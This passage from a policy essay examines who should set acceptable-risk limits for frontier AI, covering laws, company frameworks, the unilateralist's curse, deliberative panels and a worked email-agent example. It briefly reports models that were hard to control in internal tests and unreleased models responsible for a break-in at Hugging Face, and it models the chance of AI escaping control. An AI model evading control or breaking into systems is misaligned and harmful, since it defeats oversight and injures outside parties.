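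New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts or officials would have set the limit case by case by deciding which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

OpenAI's response suggests that these laws have changed what companies document more than how much risk they accept. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on how it determines that a systemic risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the document explained how its practices aligned with the Californian and European rules, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

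Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government more power, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article from the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | Who would decide how much risk is acceptable? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | In force |
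| California's SB 53 | The developer | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly the developer, since the bill has no binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could block a model | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which would have to approve advanced models before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | The regulator, with evaluators inside companies and the power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

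The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the developer of the email agent had to pay for every leak, it would have a reason to count the tenants' losses when choosing a limit. But the developer would still set the limit, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Some developers support a stronger role for government. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. If states set different limits for a model used nationwide, the strictest large state could in effect set the national limit, much as the most-averse standard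 would.

### Doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's leaders may tolerate more risk than their own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to control. Some insiders expected to find a technical solution, while others thought companies should stop training new models. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

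The sources were anonymous and gave no probabilities, so the report can't show whether staff and executives disagree about the size of the risk or about how much of it to accept. Staff know more about the models than almost anyone outside the company, so their doubts are useful evidence about the risk. Staff are a poorer guide to the public's tolerance, because their salaries and shares depend on the company's success.

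Anthropic's policy gives employees some influence. At least 200 of them receive each risk report in full, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can overrule their feedback.

Both companies are debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. That would block most outside misuse, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People outside a company can therefore bear a model's risk before anyone has decided to deploy it, and without being able to use it. A threshold that applies only to public release would not cover this risk.

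Executives can also choose to be more careful than their written policies require. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. As with Waymo's approval of its own software, the public's extra protection depended on a choice that the company could later reverse.

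### What companies may do if a rival goes first

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its new commitments depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
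| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

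None of these commitments would require Anthropic to wait if a rival had already released a highly capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic could argue that its own model added little to the existing danger. If that argument played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations.

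OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise says in its framework that it may adopt its protocols only if other developers adopt similar ones.

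Anthropic defends these exceptions by arguing that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. It says the least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk. Suppose a rival's model gives attackers a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. Attackers need only one capable model, so a second might raise the chance to just 1.1%, and its developer would prevent very little by holding it back. If instead each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second model raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99%, and holding it back removes almost half the risk. A rival's release is therefore a much weaker excuse for accepting a risk of losing control than for accepting a risk of misuse.

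The argument also assumes that rivals wouldn't respond to a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races ahead, it induces others to race too. If so, slowing down would also relieve some pressure on its rivals.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can happen even if nearly every developer is careful and nobody wants to race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe groups in which each member can independently decide to take an action that affects everyone. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the action's value and go ahead.

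Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging it acceptable. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, so:

chance of at least one release = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

| Developers able to release the model | If each has a 10% chance of approving it | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
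| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

With ten developers, each would have to reduce its chance of approving the model to about 1% to keep the public as safe as it would be with one developer at 10%.

The problem can arise even if no developer has an unusual risk tolerance. Suppose all ten developers would accept a risk of up to 0.5%, the model's true risk is 1%, and each developer is independently equally likely to estimate it at 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Each has a one-in-three chance of estimating 0.1% and releasing the model, so the chance of at least one release is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. Whether the model is released depends on the lowest estimate, even though the typical estimate is correct and all ten developers have the same limit.

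If developers' risk tolerances also differ, the most risk-tolerant developer can set the effective limit. In the earlier example with five groups, the most risk-tolerant group would accept a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. If each group ran its own AI company, a system with a 1-in-200 chance would reach the market even though four of the five companies would refuse to release it. This is the opposite of the most-averse standard, and it can happen without anyone adopting it as a policy.

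Real developers use many of the same tests and hire from one another, so their judgements should be more alike than those of the independent developers in the calculation. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would stay at 10%. But competition makes the problem worse, because the first release, even if it was a mistake, gives companies that had judged the risk correctly a reason to relax their own limits.

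### Ways to stop one developer from deciding for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should share their information, allow for the fact that the most optimistic member will act, or defer to a collective decision. A developer about to release a model should ask why its competitors haven't released theirs. If they held back similar models because they thought them too dangerous, the developer's own low estimate of the risk is probably wrong.

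A voting rule would reduce the danger more reliably. In the example with ten developers, requiring at least two to approve the model would lower the chance of release from 65% to 26%. Requiring six would lower it to about 1 in 7,000. But strict rules also block good models. If each developer had a 60% chance of approving a safe and useful model, it would get six approvals only 63% of the time. Giving each regulator a veto would block even more of them. If ten regulators each had a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a safe model, they would block it 65% of the time.

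OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better predictions. A shared metric would make it harder for each company to interpret a limit in its own favour, but somebody would still have to choose the limit. A perplexity limit is also a capability threshold, and two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one has much better safeguards.

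A week later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents their ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards. The company also wants frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, to continue only if they have structured safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

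Amodei (2026) prefers to combine example and law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy their rivals' safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This could spread popular safeguards, but it puts little pressure on a developer that can recruit without them, and one such developer is enough for the curse to apply.

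His proposed legislation would therefore require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let governments pace development at the frontier. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. A company that delays alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A law that delayed every developer by six weeks would not change their order.

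But American law wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this gives international agreement too small a role. His group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

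## How could the people exposed to a risk take part in setting the limit?

Most AI experts surveyed by the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in autumn 2024 didn't want either companies or governments to set risk limits alone (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 outside AI researchers invited, 166 took part. They rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

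| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts also rated whose input should count, giving academic institutions 1.43, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. They rated companies at least as highly as the people most affected, even though they strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process. They were neutral (−0.02) about basing risk thresholds on revealed preferences, and mildly favoured using expert opinion, limits from other industries or cost-benefit analysis.

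These answers are experts' views on public participation and don't show what the public wants. About 65% of the respondents who gave their details were men, and 61% lived in the US, Britain or France, though between a fifth and a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. Schuett and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small gap between companies and affected people may be due to chance. The OECD also held an online public consultation, promoted by email and on LinkedIn. Only 45 people responded, and at least three had also taken the expert survey.

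### What each procedure does with disagreement

A panel that includes affected people still needs a way to reach a decision when its members disagree. The main procedures settle disagreements differently, so they tend to favour different people's risk tolerance.

| Procedure | How it settles disagreement | Whose tolerance tends to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Majority vote | The median legislator's |
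| Regulator with public comment | Officials read the comments and decide | The officials', influenced by people who comment |
| Citizens' assembly | Members chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and usually vote | The median member's, after discussion |
| Stakeholder panel | Interest groups negotiate | That of the side with less to lose from deadlock |
| Structured survey of trade-offs | It doesn't | Nobody's, until someone picks a rule such as the median |

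Colorado has tried two of these procedures. In 2024 its legislature passed a law on AI systems that help make decisions about people, for instance in hiring and housing. A task force then looked for improvements, but its public interest groups and technology companies formed separate coalitions and agreed on little, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force holds final hearing and issues report*. A later compromise collapsed when the technology industry objected, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado special session leads to further delay*, and legislators postponed the law to June 2026. In March 2026 a smaller group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts agreed on changes, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree On Fix For Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026).

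The outcome of such negotiations depends heavily on what happens if they fail. Companies gain from deadlock if they may release models before the panel agrees on a limit, while their critics gain if companies must wait for an agreement. A government that sets up a stakeholder panel should choose this default first, since it could matter more than who gets a seat.

A citizens' assembly can reach a decision without a consensus. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, and surveyed them before and after they studied the arguments and met for three days. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among those who chose a side, 57% wanted to finish the reactors at the start and 59% at the end. The split had hardly changed, but the government accepted the result and resumed construction.

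A structured survey is cheaper and shows how people disagree. In the German survey reported in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 488 people read about a tenant and a landlord who both use AI in a dispute, then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks and explained why. The average rating was close to the middle of the scale, but people gave very different reasons. Some rejected any AI that replaced human judgement, while others would accept it if lawyers supervised it. A regulator could use the second answer to choose a safeguard, which a simple yes or no wouldn't allow.

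### What happened when people deliberated about AI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe for the public. The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants chose between pairs of answers and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 answers in the final pool, but participants wrote the five that ranked highest (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The top answer was a warning against relying on technology that people don't understand.

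Six participants later met OpenAI, which had promised only to consider and respond to the results. Most participants never talked to one another, so the exercise couldn't show whether discussion brings people's views closer together. The organisers also removed statements that they couldn't act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing such statements is a reasonable way to produce useful advice for a company, but in an exercise meant to find a risk limit, it would exclude the most cautious people's answer.

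In 2025, public input led OpenAI to change its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI says in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company itself decided which changes to adopt, and it left disagreements among participants to future research.

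In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in small groups and questioned experts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, supported the forum. The lab announced no changes to the companies' products.

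California's 2026 exercise was open to every resident. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part, and the state chose members of its discussion groups by lottery from volunteers. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, limiting AI's use of resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will "help guide" policy, but doesn't identify any decision they have changed.

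Participants in these exercises don't seem to have been asked what probability of a particular harm they would accept. The exercises produced priorities and conditions, which can help a regulator choose safeguards but not set a numerical limit.

When discussion narrows disagreement, it can change a limit based on the most cautious person more than one based on the median. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which the most extreme opinions in each group moved closer together after discussion, especially when members had first reflected on the issue with an AI's help. Suppose three people would accept risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% before a discussion, and 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% after it. The median is the same, but a limit based on the most cautious person is now five times as high. That would be fine if the person had learned something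 reassuring, but not if they had given in to the group. Organisers should therefore ask for each person's tolerance privately, before and after the discussion.

People can also change their minds without moving closer together. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discussions that change who agrees with whom from those that shift everyone's views in parallel. If everyone's tolerance fell by half, the limit would fall by half under either standard, and the same people would still be the most cautious.

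### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the email agent wants to sell it to landlords. The agent would read messages from 100,000 tenants. An independent assessor estimates that each tenant would have a 0.3% chance per year of a serious leak of their records. The figures in this example are invented.

To set the upper limit, the regulator starts with the tenants, who are the most exposed and have no say in whether their landlord uses the agent. It explains to a random sample of them what they would gain, such as faster repairs, and asks them privately which of a range of risks they would accept. Half would accept 0.1%, 80% would accept 0.05% and 95% would accept 0.01%. A citizens' assembly drawn from the whole population then decides what share of tenants the limit must satisfy, since users also lose something if the limit is too strict. If the assembly chooses 80%, the upper limit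 is 0.05%.

To set the lower limit, the regulator also asks the tenants at what level of risk they would stop wanting more safeguards. If 95% would stop at 0.001%, that becomes the lower limit. This is close to the most-averse standard, but it gives nobody a veto, because a system with a higher risk can still go on sale.

**Between the limits.** At 0.3%, the agent's risk is six times the upper limit, so the developer must reduce it, whatever the cost, or give up the general release. It makes the agent ask for approval before it sends anything to a new address, which lowers the risk to 0.04%. From here the ALARP rule applies. A filter that hides bank details would lower the risk to 0.01% and cost $600,000 a year, including any inconvenience to users. It would prevent 30 leaks a year:

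100,000 × (0.04% − 0.01%) = 30

If tenants value avoiding a leak at $10,000, the filter is worth $300,000 a year. The assembly has decided that a cost is grossly disproportionate only if it exceeds three times the benefit, so the developer must pay up to $900,000 and has to install the filter. Human reviewers could halve the remaining risk, but the developer doesn't have to hire them because they would cost $2 million a year and prevent only five more leaks, worth $50,000.

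Because the estimates could be wrong, the developer introduces access in stages, starting with a six-month trial. The agent reads only messages from 20,000 tenants who have agreed to take part, knowing that their yearly risk could be as high as 0.3% if the safeguards fail. The trial should produce about one leak if the risk is 0.01% a year, and five if it is at the upper limit. The regulator allows a general release only if there is at most one leak. If leaks are independent, an agent at the upper limit would pass about 4% of the time, and an agent with a 0.01% risk would pass about 74% of the time.

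| Step | Result | Whose tolerance enters |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 0.05% a year | Tenants', at the share chosen by the assembly |
| Lower limit | 0.001% a year | The more cautious tenants' |
| ALARP | Filter yes, human reviewers no | Tenants', through the value of a leak, and the assembly's, through the factor of three |
| Staged access | Trial with 20,000 tenants | Each participant's own |

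None of these steps uses the developer's tolerance of 1%. Users' tolerance of 0.5% matters only when they decide whether to use the agent. If the agent had failed the trial, the developer could still have offered it to landlords whose tenants had all agreed.

The experts in the OECD survey supported this framework's upper limit (1.25), its lower limit (0.91) and the use of ALARP between them (0.90). But they were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. A trial can improve the estimate for leaks, which are fairly common and affect few people at a time. A trial would help little with a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because the harm wouldn't be limited to people who had consented, and six months without an incident would be little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. For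 that kind of risk, the regulator would have to rely on the upper limit, a margin of safety and capability tests. The regulator would also need to set a limit on societal risk, as it would for the email agent if a single flaw could expose every inbox.

### Do people need technical knowledge?

Some of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues worried that the public, including the people most affected, often knows too little about the technology to give useful input. That is a good reason not to ask tenants to estimate the chance of a leak, but they can say whether faster repairs are worth a 0.05% risk without knowing how the filter works.

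*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* divides the work in a similar way. It argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because that work requires speed and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had helped set in advance.

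Lay people can also notice risks that specialists miss. The German respondents named 17 kinds of risk from AI legal advice, including that users might describe a dispute one-sidedly and that courts might not take the advice seriously.

A more serious difficulty is that people may struggle to tell small probabilities apart. A regulator could check a panel's figure by running a second panel separately. If one arrived at 0.05% and the other at 0.5%, the regulator would know the process wasn't yet reliable, and could use the stricter figure until it improved.

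AI models that play the part of citizens don't yet work well as a replacement for the panels, though they would be cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* describes an attempt to reproduce the South Korean panel with AI agents built from real respondents' survey records. In one set of agents, support for finishing the reactors fell from 69.5% to 45% after debate, whereas support in the real panel had risen slightly.

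### Can companies or campaigners capture a panel?

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues, as supporters of citizens' assemblies often do, that choosing members by lot protects an assembly from capture. A lottery makes it hard for a company to pack the panel, but only if the lottery draws from the whole population. Suppose 10% of people are very worried about AI and are five times as likely as others to volunteer. They would make up about 36% of the volunteers and, on average, of a panel drawn from those volunteers. AI enthusiasts could be overrepresented in the same way.

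A panel that matches the population by age, gender and education may still not reflect its range of attitudes to the risk. In the German survey, these characteristics, together with political views, AI use and several other factors, explained only about 11% of the differences in risk acceptance. Organisers should therefore also ask people about their attitude to the risk before selecting them, and choose a panel that reflects the range of answers.

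Whoever writes the questions and briefing materials also influences the result. OpenAI chose the prompts for its own exercise. The Stanford forum also had company partners, but academics and nonprofits checked its briefing materials for balance. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent bodies help set thresholds as well as check whether companies meet them. It warns that industry-wide initiatives may not count as independent, because leading developers fund them almost entirely.

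Even a well-run panel has little power if the company can ignore its answer. In the worked example, the regulator would have to commit in advance either to use the panel's figure or to publish its reasons for choosing another.

### People in other countries

A national process gives no vote to people abroad who face the same risk. This hardly matters if the email agent works only for landlords in one country, since other countries can set their own limits before they allow it. But a model that helps carry out cyberattacks can endanger people in countries that refused to allow it. The country with the laxest limit would then decide for everybody, like the boldest developer in the unilateralist's curse.

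In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global consultation in three stages. The first would use the chatbots that already reach about a billion people, and could produce draft principles within months. It would report results by region, since people in Africa and India may put more weight on development and people in the West more on privacy and precaution. In the second stage, people would correct the draft through online discussions with each other. The third would consist of local and national assemblies leading up to a global one.

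Landemore acknowledges that AI companies would control the models that summarise people's answers, and that those models often have more extreme values than the average person. The final document would not be legally binding. It would work more like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which still puts pressure on governments even though they violate it.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that a global assembly could also help rivals slow down together (2026). Evaluators who work for a lab and apply its own risk thresholds can't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. An assembly independent of both labs and governments might be more credible, though it would need access to information that companies and states want to keep secret.

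Deliberation across borders is possible. About 2,000 randomly selected people have taken part in European Citizens' Panels, but the EU already has shared institutions that can act on their advice. Patel and Wilson wrote in March 2025, in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, that organisers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make such deliberation part of international AI governance.

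A panel that represented the world's population would look very different from the ones companies have assembled so far. Of 1,000 people chosen at random worldwide, about 40 would live in the United States. In OpenAI's exercise, about a third of the participants lived there, and every participant had to be able to read English.

Until a global body exists, a national regulator could include people abroad when it samples the most exposed group, and refuse to let any of them face a higher risk than its own residents. That would protect foreigners from a government that cared only about its own citizens. The limit could still be too strict for people in a poorer country who would accept more risk in return for an AI doctor, and their government could not overrule the decision if the developer did not release the model anywhere.
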